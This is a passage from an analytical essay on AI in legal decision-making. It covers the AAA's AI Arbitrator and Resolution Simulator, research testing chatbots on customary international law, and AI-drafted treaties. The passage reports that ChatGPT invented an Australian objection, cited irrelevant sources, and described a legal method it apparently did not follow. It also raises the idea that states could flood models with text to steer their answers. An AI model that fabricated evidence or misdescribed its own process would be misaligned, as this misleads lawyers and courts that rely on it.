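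The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) require both parties to consent. The claimant pays 2,500 dollars, and the respondent has ten business days to agree. If the respondent refuses, the association refunds the fee, and the case goes to ordinary arbitration if the parties' contract provides for it. Parties who agree consent to "a preliminary decision" by the AI, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises as needed, validates and finalises. The association's earlier version of this clause did not mention revising.

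The American Arbitration Association stresses on its user page, *AI Arbitrator*, that the software "does not make case decisions on its own". That is compatible with the rules, but "preliminary decision" more frankly describes a draft that names a winner and a sum.

| Stage | What the AI produces | Who checks it | Do the parties see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | Descriptions of the claims, exhibits and legal authorities | The party that filed them | Yes |
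| Case summary | The parties' positions, the key issues and a timeline | Both parties, then the arbitrator | Yes |
| Issue analyses | Reasoning on each key issue | The arbitrator | No |
| Draft award | Brief reasons, the sum and the division of costs | The arbitrator | No |
| Signature | Nothing | The arbitrator takes responsibility | They see the signed award |

When the parties check the summaries, they can catch omissions that a judge reviewing a draft cannot catch alone. In the invented rent claim, a tenant who saw a summary first would have noticed that his email was missing and said so. Each party knows its own evidence and has a strong reason to complain when the software omits it. The check is weaker when a party is absent or careless, because the case goes ahead even if one side files nothing.

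The AI also selects the human arbitrator who will check its work, drawing from the association's roster. The rules do not specify how it chooses. The arbitrator must disclose any conflict of interest, and a party who objects, for example because of bias, gets a different arbitrator. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) reports that the arbitrator reads the summaries and the parties' comments, then confirms the structure for the AI's legal analysis. A careful arbitrator can therefore form a view before seeing a proposed result, although nothing requires her to write it down.

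After the parties approve the summary, they see nothing more until the award is signed. Suppose a subcontractor claims 40,000 dollars for extra work that the site manager ordered by text message, and the contract requires a written order. The summary includes the message, so the subcontractor approves it. The AI's analysis then treats a text message as insufficient, and the draft rejects the claim. The subcontractor might know of a ruling to the contrary, but he doesn't learn of the problem until he reads the signed award. By then, the arbitrator may correct only clerical, typographical or calculation errors.

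Human arbitrators do not usually show their drafts to the parties either, because secrecy lets them change their minds freely. That reason does not apply to the AI's analysis, which the association could release for comment before the arbitrator starts to deliberate. Releasing it would take time and invite another round of argument, which would reduce the savings.

### How much review does 2,500 dollars buy?

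The arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft. The rules require her to be diligent but set no minimum for how much of the file she must read. In March 2026, Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* noted that the association had published no firm guidance on how thoroughly she should review the submissions or the award.

Time and money will limit her review. The award is due five business days after the parties' feedback deadline, and the $2,500 fee covers both the association's administration and her pay. If she receives $1,500 and normally charges $400 an hour, that pays for less than four hours to read the summaries, comment on the issue analyses, check the exhibits and revise the draft. That may be enough for a dispute over one invoice, but for a 600-page file she would have to rely on the summaries or work for less than her usual rate.

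A losing party who suspects that the arbitrator relied too heavily on the draft will have trouble proving it. By accepting the rules, parties agree not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff to testify, and neither can be held liable for mistakes. A party can ask for copies of case documents, but the association decides which are confidential, and it may well treat the draft as confidential.

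The association says the tool cuts costs by 35 to 45 per cent and time by 20 to 25 per cent. The National Law Review reports that the comparison is with traditional documents-only construction cases, which are already cheap for arbitration. The association's page for the tool doesn't give the number of cases behind these figures or the share of drafts that arbitrators changed.

The time figures are also hard to reconcile. Both Akin and Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reported that cases would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a saving of 40 to 50 per cent. A saving of 20 to 25 per cent would reduce the range only to about 45 to 60 days. If both parties use all the time the rules allow, even a case without a counterclaim takes 45 business days, or nine weeks, plus the feedback stage. So much of the saving must come from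 parties who file early.

Speed and cost also don't measure whether the awards are right. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* says that an AI Governance Committee oversees compliance, ethics and the system's outputs, and that the arbitrator is ultimately responsible for catching errors. Both the committee and the arbitrator belong to the association or depend on it for work. If the tool handles disputes covered by the AI Act, it would probably count as high-risk from December 2027, and the association would then also owe duties to an outside regulator.

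The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (September 2026) reported that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who do not. Regular users may have learned that the tools work. But people who already trusted AI may have been the first to use it, or a long run of good drafts may have led regular users to check less.

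The association now accepts commercial as well as construction cases, provided they involve two parties and are decided on documents alone. Bloomberg Government reported that the association expects to extend the tool to consumer and employment disputes eventually. In August, a Canadian rival, ADR Chambers, launched aiADR, a service for small disputes that leaves more to the software (ADR Chambers, 2026). The AI makes the findings and reaches the decision, and a human arbitrator then confirms that the reasoning is sound before releasing the award. On that description, the arbitrator joins only after the AI has written the award, which would make it harder to show that she exercised her own judgment.

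### Rehearsing in front of the machine

In March 2026, the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced the Resolution Simulator, which turns the AI Arbitrator into a forecasting tool. One party uploads its papers and receives a non-binding simulated decision, which the party can use to plan its legal strategy, prepare for negotiations or decide whether to settle. The tool covers documents-only construction disputes, and the American Arbitration Association (2026) also included commercial ones in its press version of the announcement.

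The American Arbitration Association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* maintains that the AI Arbitrator and the Simulator are separate tools, because the first supports a decision and the second supports planning. But both use the same reasoning and analysis. Unlike an ordinary predictor, which estimates what some other decision-maker will do, the Simulator gives a party a preview of the system that will draft its award.

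Lerner (2026), in *Arbitration*, advises parties to write with the AI's reading in mind, using clear headings and well-ordered exhibits, and suggests the Simulator for a trial run. Suppose a contractor tries five versions of the same claim and receives simulated awards of 20,000, 24,000, 31,000, 22,000 and 27,000 dollars. It will file the third version because that received the highest award. This is not dishonest, and lawyers have long rehearsed before mock panels, but a mock panel does not draft the real award. The arbitrator sees only the version that worked best and cannot tell whether its higher simulated award came from better evidence or from wording that suits the model.

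The preview may be wrong because the other side's evidence could change the result. A contractor can also write its opponent's case, but will probably write it badly. Researchers could run the Simulator on both sides' papers from finished cases and compare its decisions with the signed awards. Close agreement would help anyone selling forecasts, but like a low override rate, it would not show whether the arbitrators had checked the drafts.

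### What the guidelines ask of arbitrators

In their guidelines on AI, the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, a professional body based in London, and the Silicon Valley Arbitration & Mediation Center both allow arbitrators to use it but tell them to make the decision themselves. The Chartered Institute encourages arbitrators to consult the parties before using AI, while the Silicon Valley centre leaves disclosure to be settled case by case. The AAA's guidance is stricter on disclosure, according to Bloomberg Government. It requires arbitrators to tell the parties which tools they use, verify outputs against trusted sources and exercise independent judgment.

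The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts arbitration rules and model laws, has published on its website *Practical Exposure to AI* (Didia, 2026), a set of slides by an association's head of technology. Didia writes that the core question is "governance, not adoption". This is the association's view, not UN guidance.

Akin points out that the AI Arbitrator goes further than the uses of AI that existing guidelines address. Those guidelines mostly concern an arbitrator who takes a case and then uses an AI tool. In the AAA's procedure, the software organises the case before an arbitrator joins it. Disclosure is easy, since nobody can enter the procedure without knowing about the AI. Non-delegation is harder to satisfy, because the software analyses the issues and proposes the result before the arbitrator has committed herself to anything. Er argues that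 she has to be an active editor rather than a "passive endorser". The guidelines cannot be used to determine which role she played in a given case, and they generally bind her only if the parties or the institution adopt them.

### How far can consent go?

Consent is a good reason to allow a lot of automation in a small dispute between two businesses. Few people would think the state should stop them from settling it by tossing a coin. Suppose two builders disagree about 20,000 dollars, and ordinary arbitration would cost each of them 8,000 dollars, while the AI version would cost 5,000. Even if the AI version reached the wrong result in an extra 2 per cent of cases, each builder could reasonably accept an added risk worth about 400 dollars to save 3,000.

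An arbitral award is easier to enforce than an agreement to settle a dispute by coin toss. If the loser of the toss refuses to pay, the winner has to sue for breach of contract, whereas a court will turn an award into a judgment after very limited review. Amy Schmitz, a law professor quoted by Bloomberg Government, doubts that a court would enforce an award that no human had signed. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 does require American courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, which might seem to include an agreement to obey a machine.

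Awards drafted with AI may also be harder to enforce abroad. The New York Convention covers awards "made by arbitrators", and a court may refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with its own country's public policy, whatever the parties have agreed. Akin thinks a human signature reduces these risks without removing them.

Consent also limits what the arbitrator may do. Parties who choose the AI Arbitrator accept a machine's draft on condition that a human reviews it. If she signs without reading, they have not received the procedure they agreed to, and the Quebec court annulled Jeanniot's award on that ground. American courts may be less willing to step in. David Horton, another law professor, told Bloomberg Government that they generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning, and he doubted that one hallucinated citation would justify overturning an award. LaPaglia's challenge to the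 Valve award ended in December 2025 without a ruling on the arbitrator's alleged use of ChatGPT, because the case raised no federal question and the sum fell short of the 75,000 dollars that federal jurisdiction required. Many of the low-value disputes for which the AAA built its tool could likewise go only to state courts.

The parties also need to know what they are agreeing to. Two builders can weigh a 2 per cent difference in errors only if someone has measured it. Er wants institutions to disclose how much the AI does and what data it learned from, under rules the parties cannot waive. It would be at least as useful to disclose the share of awards in which the arbitrator changed the AI's result, because that would help indicate how much human judgment the parties are paying for.

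Consent is much weaker in the consumer and employment cases to which the association hopes to expand. A company usually writes the arbitration clause long before any dispute, and an employee who wants the job signs it. Under the current rules, the respondent can still refuse the AI when a claim arrives. If companies could obtain consent to the AI in advance through a standard contract, consumers and employees would have no real chance to refuse. An employer would also have an advantage in using the system because it might rehearse and argue fifty similar claims, learning each time what the software accepts, while each employee argues one.

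California's Senate approved a bill in January 2026 that would bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. Horton warned that a categorical ban might conflict with federal law, which protects the parties' freedom to arbitrate as they choose. A ban on full automation would also stop two builders from agreeing to use an AI arbitrator when that suits them both. A legislature could instead let parties agree to an AI arbitrator only after their dispute has arisen, when each knows what is at stake and can still refuse. This rule would leave the builders free to choose and keep an employer from choosing an AI arbitrator when it hires someone, though it too might be challenged under federal law.

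## Who checks AI that identifies state practice?

A mistaken statement about customary international law can affect far more parties than an award drafted by software, which binds only the two companies that accept it, because custom binds states that never agreed to it in writing. Custom also has no official text against which a lawyer could check a machine's answer. The lawyer has to prove that a rule exists using evidence of what governments do and say, a task that chatbots now offer to do in seconds.

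### How lawyers establish a custom

In 2018, the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted 16 conclusions on how to identify customary international law. A lawyer must look separately for its two elements, general practice and the acceptance of that practice as law (*opinio juris*). For example, governments almost everywhere roll out a red carpet for visiting presidents, but this is only a courtesy because none believes that the law requires it.

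Practice includes physical acts, such as stopping a foreign ship, and verbal ones, such as a diplomatic protest. Statutes and court rulings also count. Public statements, government legal opinions and votes on UN resolutions can be evidence of *opinio juris*. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, but the commission set no minimum number of states or years. Silence can also show acceptance if a state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

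The commission also said that states make custom, with some help from international organisations, and that campaign groups do not. It treated scholars' writings only as an aid to finding the rules.

A state can escape a customary rule as a persistent objector if it objected clearly while the rule was forming and has maintained its objection since. In 1951, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, said a supposed ten-mile limit on closing off bays would not have bound Norway anyway, because Norway had always opposed applying it to its coast. Persistent objection does not exempt a state from the most fundamental rules, known as *jus cogens*, such as the ban on torture.

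### Two hundred states to search

Reading 20 documents from each of the UN's 193 members, at half an hour per document, would take a lawyer 1,930 hours, or nearly a year of full-time work on a single rule. The International Committee of the Red Cross took ten years to complete its study of the customary laws of war, which examined 50 states in depth. Deeks argued in 2020 that text-analysis software would have made the work far faster. Keyword searches miss many relevant documents because governments describe similar acts in different words. A program that groups documents by theme can connect one government's "freedom of navigation" with another's "disputed islands".

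Software might also correct an old imbalance in whose practice lawyers cite. The United States and Britain have long published digests of their practice, so lawyers draw on them heavily. Deeks cites research by the legal scholar Ryan Scoville, who found that academic claims of custom rely overwhelmingly on Western practice. Nearly all the Latin American republics published diplomatic papers too, but mostly without an index. Software can search unindexed papers much more easily than a person can.

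Deeks thought the main obstacle was that much of the record was not digital. In 2018, the UN Secretariat found reference works covering the executive conduct of 192 states and the court decisions of 184, but some of the underlying papers were available only in physical archives. Governments keep other papers secret, and some military and intelligence operations go unreported.

### Forty minutes with ChatGPT and Meta AI

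In *Large Language Models and International Law* (2025), Deeks and Hollis asked ChatGPT and Meta AI about customary international law and compared the answers with their own expertise. The questioning took less than 40 minutes and produced more than 40 pages of text. The ChatGPT model, with training data up to July 2024, was early by today's standards.

| Question | Answer | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
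| Does custom prohibit torture? | Yes | Nigeria's real Anti-Torture Act of 2017, but also two Chinese rulings that may not be about torture |
| Does custom prohibit the death penalty? | No | From ChatGPT, a count by Amnesty International; from Meta AI, an ICJ opinion and a UN resolution that do not exist |
| Does custom allow a territorial sea of 15 nautical miles? | No | An Australian objection to a wider claim, with no source for it |
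| Is a state responsible for armed groups that it directs or controls? | Yes | A single irrelevant report for the views of ten states |

The answers in the second column are sound, as is some of ChatGPT's reasoning. When Deeks and Hollis suggested that states with the death penalty might be persistent objectors, ChatGPT's response was that such widespread disagreement meant there was no general practice yet, and so no rule to object to.

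Both models gave less careful answers when Deeks and Hollis asked how many states would have to abolish the death penalty before custom prohibited it. ChatGPT's answer was 75 to 80 per cent, while Meta AI's was that some scholars would require 100 to 120 states and others only 50 to 70. ChatGPT listed 55 states that still used the penalty. If the other 138 UN members all counted as abolitionist, they would make up 72 per cent of the membership, which is below ChatGPT's threshold but enough for either of Meta AI's. The International Law Commission's conclusions support none of these numbers.

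ChatGPT cited two real Chinese cases in which courts had overturned convictions that involved confessions under torture. In both, someone else had confessed to the crime, which may have been the main reason for the decisions. If so, the cases are little evidence of whether China accepts a legal ban on torture. A lawyer who only checked that the cases existed would have missed this.

### An objection that Australia never made

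States may normally claim a territorial sea of up to 12 nautical miles (about 22 kilometres), but Peru has claimed 200. When Deeks and Hollis asked ChatGPT who had objected, it named the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan and the European Union. They then asked for evidence about Australia. ChatGPT's sources confirmed that Australia supports a 12-mile limit for its own waters, but contained nothing resembling an objection to Peru's claim. When they questioned it further, ChatGPT said there was no evidence that Australia had objected.

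The answer was a reasonable guess, because a country that keeps to 12 miles probably does disapprove of 200. But the test in customary law is what Australia did. A protest would be an act of practice against Peru's claim, whereas silence might, in some circumstances, count as acceptance of it. Relying on the guess could therefore have meant counting a state that said nothing as one that objected.

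ChatGPT's answer to the question about armed groups was wrong on a larger scale. Lawyers agree that a state is responsible for groups it directs or controls, but they disagree about how much control is required. Under the ICJ's "effective control" test, the state must control the operation in which the violation occurred. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test, which requires only "overall control" of the group. ChatGPT called effective control the dominant view and said that ten states of the Global South, from South Africa to the Philippines, supported the general rule.

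It cited the same report for all ten, a University of Pretoria Centre for Human Rights report on violence against gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people in Africa. The report uses the words "effective control" once, where it calls on states to ensure that agents under their control do not commit such violence. It contains no evidence of what any of the ten governments thinks the law is, and six of them are outside Africa.

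When told that this was a poor source, ChatGPT suggested looking at what each state had said in its regional organisation. One of the records it then named was from a real African Union meeting on Boko Haram, the Nigerian armed group. Deeks and Hollis checked the record and found no mention of control or state responsibility.

A customary rule exists only because of what states have done and accepted, so a lawyer who cannot produce evidence of this has only an assertion. In most other legal research, a bad citation for a correct rule can be corrected. A statute, for example, remains in force even if a lawyer gives the wrong section number. The models were most reliable on questions that any textbook answers and least reliable on the views of particular states, which textbooks leave out and a foreign ministry would most want help finding.

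### The method described and the method used

Deeks and Hollis asked ChatGPT what method it used. It replied that it looked for state practice and *opinio juris*, and described a way of assessing each that was close to what the International Law Commission recommends. When they asked in a separate chat how it worked technically, it replied that it predicted likely words from patterns in its training and was "not independently evaluating evidence of state practice".

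The second reply is closer to how such a model works, but ChatGPT produced both replies by predicting text that suits the question, and neither is a record of what happened inside the model when it answered about Peru. The failed sources are better evidence of how it reached that answer. If ChatGPT had reasoned from documents to a conclusion, it would have had an Australian document to show. It seems to have produced the conclusion first and then text that looked like support.

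A judge or ministry lawyer deciding whether to trust a model's answer will naturally ask how the model reached it. She will get a reassuring and correct description of the method the law requires, whether or not the model used that method.

### Giving the model the documents

Current systems can search the web and open documents before they answer, which should prevent some of these failures, but comparable tests of such systems on custom are hard to find. The nearest recent evidence concerns how an ordinary speaker would understand a law's words, a question American judges often ask and on which some have consulted language models. In controlled experiments, *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that the models' answers were not robust enough to be treated as authoritative. The tasks differ, but in both, lawyers are tempted to assume that a model trained on a great deal of text must reflect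 what most people, or most states, think.

The legal scholar Tamar Megiddo is more hopeful about machines that work from a defined body of evidence. In *Knowledge Production, Big Data, and Data-driven Customary International Law* (2021), she observed that international courts have often relied on anecdotes and impressions, while some scholars had begun to gather large datasets and analyse them by computer. This approach could give small states more weight and let lawyers from more countries take part, working in more languages. But it also requires money and technical skill, which again favours rich countries.

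In a 2025 manuscript that Deeks and Hollis discuss, Megiddo argues that evidence of custom, once scarce, is now abundant. She tested language models on existing datasets in two preliminary experiments. One examined whether a military occupation can become unlawful, and the other whether existing custom obliges states to prevent the harm that their greenhouse gas emissions cause abroad.

The ICJ has since answered a question close to the second one. Its advisory opinion on climate change identified a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the climate system (Mayer, 2026, *The ICJ’s application of customary international law to climate change mitigation*). Customary duties largely mirror those in the Paris Agreement and bind every state, including former parties such as the United States (ASIL Insights, 2025).

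The opinion is of limited use as an answer key for testing a machine. A model trained after the court ruled could repeat the ruling without weighing any state practice. The court also had to decide how much weight to give the objections of several states, which argued that the duty to prevent harm did not extend to the climate because emissions are cumulative and global. A dataset can show how many states objected, but that number doesn't settle how much their objections matter.

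The abundant material also covers states unevenly. The legal scholar Thomas Burri set out to code more than 10,000 pages of submissions from 91 states and international organisations for a research project on the climate case. Reading them at two minutes a page would take over 330 hours, so there is a strong case for using software. But 91 is less than half the UN's membership, even though the case concerned every country. Even a model that summarised the submissions perfectly would have nothing from the states that didn't make one.

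### When the answer becomes the law

Deeks and Hollis worry most about the model's role as "corruptor". Because of automation bias, lawyers may come to treat a model's answers as the law itself, even when ordinary research would contradict them. If a model is influenced more by the volume of text than by its source, scholars and campaign groups, who publish a great deal, may shape its answers more than governments do, although governments' views count for more in law and are harder to find.

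Suppose 40 states have each published one document on a proposed rule, with 15 in favour and 25 against. Scholars and campaign groups have published another 960 texts, all in favour. A model that judged support by the number of texts would put it at 97.5 per cent, although most of the states that spoke had rejected the rule. If one of the opposing states then posted 3,000 web pages repeating its view, 76 per cent of the texts would oppose the rule, even though no government had changed its position. Under the International Law Commission's conclusions, that state would still count as one state.

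Real models do not simply count texts, since developers filter and weight their training data. Deeks and Hollis present the idea as a hypothesis and say they lack the data to prove it. Their results are mixed. On a technical question about treaties, ChatGPT's answer seemed to favour the view of the UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts, over the views of states that disagree with it. But both models answered that custom permits the death penalty, even though abolitionist groups have written an enormous amount on the subject. Those groups may concede that custom does not yet prohibit it, in which case the answers still followed the texts. A better test would use rules that scholars call customary but most governments reject.

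The concern about flooding holds even if the hypothesis is false, because a government only has to believe that volume works to start publishing text for machines to read. Retrieval might make this easier, because new pages could influence an answer as soon as a search engine finds them, without anyone training another model.

Custom is unusually exposed to this kind of manipulation because states' mistakes about it can help create it. Lawyers have long puzzled over how a new custom starts, since states are supposed to follow it out of a sense of obligation before any obligation exists. One answer is that some states are mistaken about the law, and the mistake spreads until most states share it. If 30 foreign ministries act on the same wrong answer from one model, a later researcher will see 30 governments in agreement and will be unable to tell that the model advised them all.

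A court is unlikely to interrupt this process. The ICJ normally decides disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and no judge reviews a ministry lawyer's memo on what custom requires. Another government may protest if it notices and has an interest in doing so.

### Were humans any better?

Defenders of the models can reply that lawyers never searched the practice of 200 states either. *The Illusion of Gold-Digging* (2024) notes that custom is especially open to the charge of being "mere assertion", a creation of the courts. In its climate opinion, the ICJ dealt with the duty to prevent environmental harm as part of the applicable law in eight paragraphs, and returned later to what the duty requires. The court could be brief because it had recognised the duty in earlier cases, but when a court relies on its earlier cases, its own statements gradually replace evidence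 from states.

Scholars influenced customary international law long before AI models were trained on their articles. The American international lawyer Louis Sohn wrote in the 1990s that states never really make human rights law, and that "the people that care" do, mainly meaning professors and textbook authors. Some government lawyers resent this influence. In *Identifying Customary LOAC in Practice* (2023), lawyers who advise Israel's armed forces complain that academic claims about the customary law of armed conflict often lack adequate support or a recognisable method, so they collect state practice themselves. Israel has not joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a major treaty on the conduct of war, so custom is a main source of its obligations. Its lawyers have a professional reason to want good evidence of custom, but their client also benefits when a claimed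 rule is rejected for lack of evidence.

The reply that human researchers are selective too works against anyone who compares a model with an ideal researcher, but it is a weaker defence of relying on the model, because human selectivity can be detected. A court names the practice it relied on, dissenting judges can list what it ignored, and a count like Scoville's can show that a scholar cites only Western states. A popular model would repeat one selection for everyone, much as a single machine judge would repeat one bias, and if it gave no sources, readers could not see what it had selected.

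### A UN model, or a longer checklist

Deeks and Hollis suggest that an international institution might build its own language model that gives states' documents their proper weight against commentary. The UN is the obvious candidate. Political scientists have already trained and tested four language models on Security Council records from 1994 to 2024. A UN model could label each passage by author to distinguish a government's statement from an advocate's.

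A UN model would solve only part of the problem. UN documents contain speeches, votes and reports, but few of the domestic rulings, military manuals and private diplomatic notes that also count as practice. States with large missions in New York and Geneva also submit more documents. Deeks and Hollis accept that states could try to steer a UN model through how much they submit and what it says. An answer from the UN's own system would carry more authority than one from ChatGPT, which would make automation bias worse if the answer were wrong. A searchable collection that returns the documents, sorted by state, and leaves the conclusion to the reader would have most of the benefits with less of that risk.

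Deeks and Hollis recommend treating any AI tool as a professor treats a student researcher, using its work as a starting point and verifying it. For custom, the person checking must open each source and ask whether a state produced it, whether it concerns the rule in question, and whether it shows practice, *opinio juris* or neither. The Pretoria report fails all three tests. If a model offers three sources for each of 100 states and each source takes 15 minutes to check, the checking takes 75 hours, far longer than a 40-minute chat but much less than the 1,930 hours for the search from scratch.

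Checking the sources on a list cannot reveal what the list omits, as with the tenant's email in the rent claim. A ministry could estimate the omissions by having a researcher who has not seen the list search by hand for documents from ten randomly chosen states. If she finds 40 relevant documents and the model had listed 28 of them, it is probably missing around 30 per cent of what a person could find. The sample should include states that publish little in English, since an average could hide the fact that a model finds almost nothing from Benin if it finds nearly everything from Britain.

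Each state is the best judge of an entry about its own practice. The International Law Commission already asks governments for information about their practice, and anyone who compiles a machine-assisted survey could send each state its entry to check before publication. Australia's lawyers would have spotted the imaginary protest immediately. But a foreign ministry with few lawyers may never answer, and the compiler should not record its silence as approval.

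## Who checks AI that drafts treaties?

Whoever drafts a treaty helps to make law, even though the draft binds nobody until states accept it. The drafting matters to adjudication because courts and arbitral tribunals may have to interpret the words for decades. Unlike a draft judgment, which is wrong if it misapplies the law to a case, a draft treaty has no right answer to check it against. It fails when its words do something the state did not want, and only people who know what the state wants can notice.

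### From draft to binding law

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out how states conclude, interpret and correct treaties. It doesn't regulate who writes the first draft. Software can write one, but people must take several further steps before the text binds a state.

| Checkpoint | What has to happen | Weakness if software wrote the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A person represents the state, by office or with a document called full powers | The representative may not have studied the text |
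| Adoption | All the negotiating states consent to the text; at a conference, two thirds normally suffice | Delegations may have read only summaries |
| Domestic approval | A parliament or other body approves the treaty, where national law requires it | It sees the text late and can rarely rewrite it |
| Consent to be bound | The state signs, ratifies or otherwise accepts | Consent covers clauses that nobody discussed |
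| Correction | The states agree that the text contains an error | One state may like the other's mistake |

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines full powers as a document that designates "a person or persons" to represent a state, so a ministry could not give them to a program. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can represent their state without full powers. An ambassador can also adopt the text of a treaty with the country where she serves without them, but normally needs them to bind her own state to it.

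Correction is the weakest safeguard. Under Article 79 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a corrected text normally replaces the faulty one from the start, but only if the states agree that there was an error. A state can also withdraw its consent if it was mistaken about a fact essential to that consent, but not if its own conduct contributed to the mistake or if it only misjudged what a clause would do.

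A ministry could be bound by a treaty clause that it adopts from foreign software without checking, much as Thailand was bound by a French map. In 1904, Siam (now Thailand) and France, which then controlled Cambodia, agreed on a border that followed a watershed. Siam lacked the technical means to map it and asked French officers to do so. Their map put the temple of Preah Vihear on the Cambodian side, and Siam accepted the map without objection. Thailand later argued that the map departed from the watershed, but the International Court of Justice held in 1962 that Thailand was bound by its acceptance.

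### Predicting clauses from 1,628 treaties

The first generation of drafting tools worked on bilateral investment treaties, in which two states promise to protect each other's investors. Alschner and Skougarevskiy (2016), in *Can Robots Write Treaties?*, trained a neural network that predicted treaty text one character at a time. Its single articles read as if a lawyer had written them, but its whole treaties made little legal sense. They therefore let users choose the contents and filter the results. Their 2017 paper, *Towards an Automated Production of Legal Texts Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, improved the method, and COHUBICOL's *Mapping BITs RNN framework and dedicated tool* (2022), a review from a research project on computational law, describes the steps:

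1. They split 1,628 English-language treaties into 22,632 articles and labelled each by subject, such as expropriation.
2. They trained a separate model on each subject, repeating recent treaties more often so that older practice would not dominate.
3. Each model generated 150 texts of 100,000 characters.
4. A filter picked the passages closest to real treaties that the user had chosen. A slider for bargaining power changed which country's treaties served as the target.

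The filter measured closeness in two ways. The first took all the different five-character sequences in two texts and calculated the share that appeared in only one of them. "Shall be paid" and "must be paid" contain 13 different sequences between them and share 4, so their distance is 9/13, or 0.69. "Shall be paid" and "may be paid" contain 12 and share 4, so their distance is 0.67. By this measure, turning a duty into an option is a smaller change than replacing one word for a duty with another. The second measure compared the typical contexts of words, which captures meaning better, but it can also place "shall" and "may" close together because they often occur in the same contexts.

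COHUBICOL also objects that the tool drafts clause by clause, although a treaty has to work as a whole. Suppose the definitions limit "investor" to companies, but the article on disputes allows "any national" to bring a claim. Each article is normal by itself, but together they leave a tribunal to decide whether an individual shareholder can sue. The tool also treats a state's past preferences as its current ones, so it cannot take account of a minister who changed the policy last month. The slider is based on the assumption that treaty terms shift in proportion to bargaining power, which COHUBICOL doubts.

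The data were also incomplete. Only about half of investment agreements are in English, according to SNIS (2020), a Swiss research network, so a tool trained on the English texts has less data on states that negotiate in French or Spanish. Alschner and Skougarevskiy used the tool to predict a treaty that China and the United States were then negotiating, but the talks stalled, so nobody could compare the prediction with a signed text.

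Human drafters also inherit old wording. IISD's *Mappinginvestmenttreaties.com*, an article about the same mapping project, reports that Israel copied from British treaties when designing its own. It also reports that Britain's treaties were twice as consistent with each other as Egypt's or Pakistan's, perhaps because Britain more often got its own template accepted. Alschner and Skougarevskiy hoped that starting from a computer-generated compromise would reduce such imbalances. Whether it does depends on the slider, because a weaker state that starts from a draft already allowing for its weakness may concede points it could have won.

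### A treaty in fifteen seconds

Deeks pointed out in 2020 that such a tool works only where many similar treaties exist. Language models learn from much more than treaties, so they can also try to draft one on a subject with no close precedent. Deeks and Hollis asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot to draft a treaty banning AI in nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders order a launch. The text had to be acceptable to all five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

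ChatGPT's draft banned using AI to automate launch decisions or as part of the command system. It allowed AI for logistics, for limited advice to human decision-makers, and for early warning if the early-warning system was separate from the command system. For verification, it proposed a UN mechanism, annual reports and inspections by independent experts. Deeks and Hollis found that the draft contained almost everything they would have expected. The models produced first drafts in fifteen seconds, while the two lawyers would have needed at least several days.

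A few days later, they gave ChatGPT its own draft again. It suggested defining "direct human control" more clearly and drawing a clearer line between defence systems and nuclear command. Both suggestions were good, but they concern the terms that determine what the treaty bans. For example, an AI warning system might detect incoming missiles and send the alert straight to a president who has minutes to respond. Governments would probably argue about whether that system is separate from command more than about anything else in the treaty. The first draft looked complete but didn't settle that question.

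Deeks and Hollis also asked ChatGPT how an American diplomat could persuade China to join. ChatGPT produced eight arguments, including that AI raises the risk of accidental escalation, which matters to China because it promises not to use nuclear weapons first. It also listed ways to convince China that the United States would not cheat: independent scrutiny, joint technical workshops, and an American law against putting AI in the command system. Deeks and Hollis said they would not have thought of some of these ideas. The proposed law would make it harder for a president to cheat, though Congress could repeal it.

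They judged the models favourably, crediting them with speed, creativity and general expertise, but still wanted experts to develop the drafts. Their evidence is two drafts that they assessed themselves, with no other state taking part. They also knew what such treaties should contain, and a delegation without that knowledge would find the drafts much harder to judge.

### A policy choice in a standard clause

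Their second request was for an extradition treaty between the United States and China, which have none. Most of ChatGPT's draft followed the usual American pattern, but two grounds for refusing extradition did not. One allowed a state to refuse because of the death penalty, and the other required it to refuse if it had "substantial grounds for believing" that the request was a pretext for persecution. Deeks and Hollis considered both sensible for a treaty with China.

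Either country could invoke either clause. If China could refuse extradition because of the death penalty, an American state that has it might be unable to get a murder suspect back unless prosecutors promised not to seek it. That may be a good bargain, but someone in Washington should decide whether to make it. A tool trained only on the 116 extradition treaties the United States already has would probably have left out the death penalty clause, which is also a policy choice.

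The list of protected grounds is harder to check. Deeks and Hollis quote two other versions of the persecution clause, from the American treaty with Ireland and the UN's model extradition treaty.

| Protection | ChatGPT's draft | US–Ireland treaty | UN model treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, religion, nationality, political opinion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gender or sex | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ethnic origin | No | No | Yes |
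| A genuine request, but unfair treatment likely afterwards | No | No | Yes |

When ChatGPT was asked why it had included the clause, its answer mentioned the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim ethnic group in China. But the draft does not list ethnic origin. Suppose China requests the extradition of a non-religious Uyghur for theft, and American officials believe the real reason is his ethnicity. They would have to argue that "race" or "nationality" covers ethnicity, and China could reply that the UN model lists ethnic origin separately. If the theft charge were genuine but his trial likely to be unfair, the draft might not protect him.

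A delegation with an afternoon to review thirty articles would probably approve this one, because everything in it is familiar and nothing indicates that a longer list exists. To find what is missing, a reviewer would have to think of comparing the clause with the UN model, which takes a few minutes.

### Whose intention should a tribunal look for?

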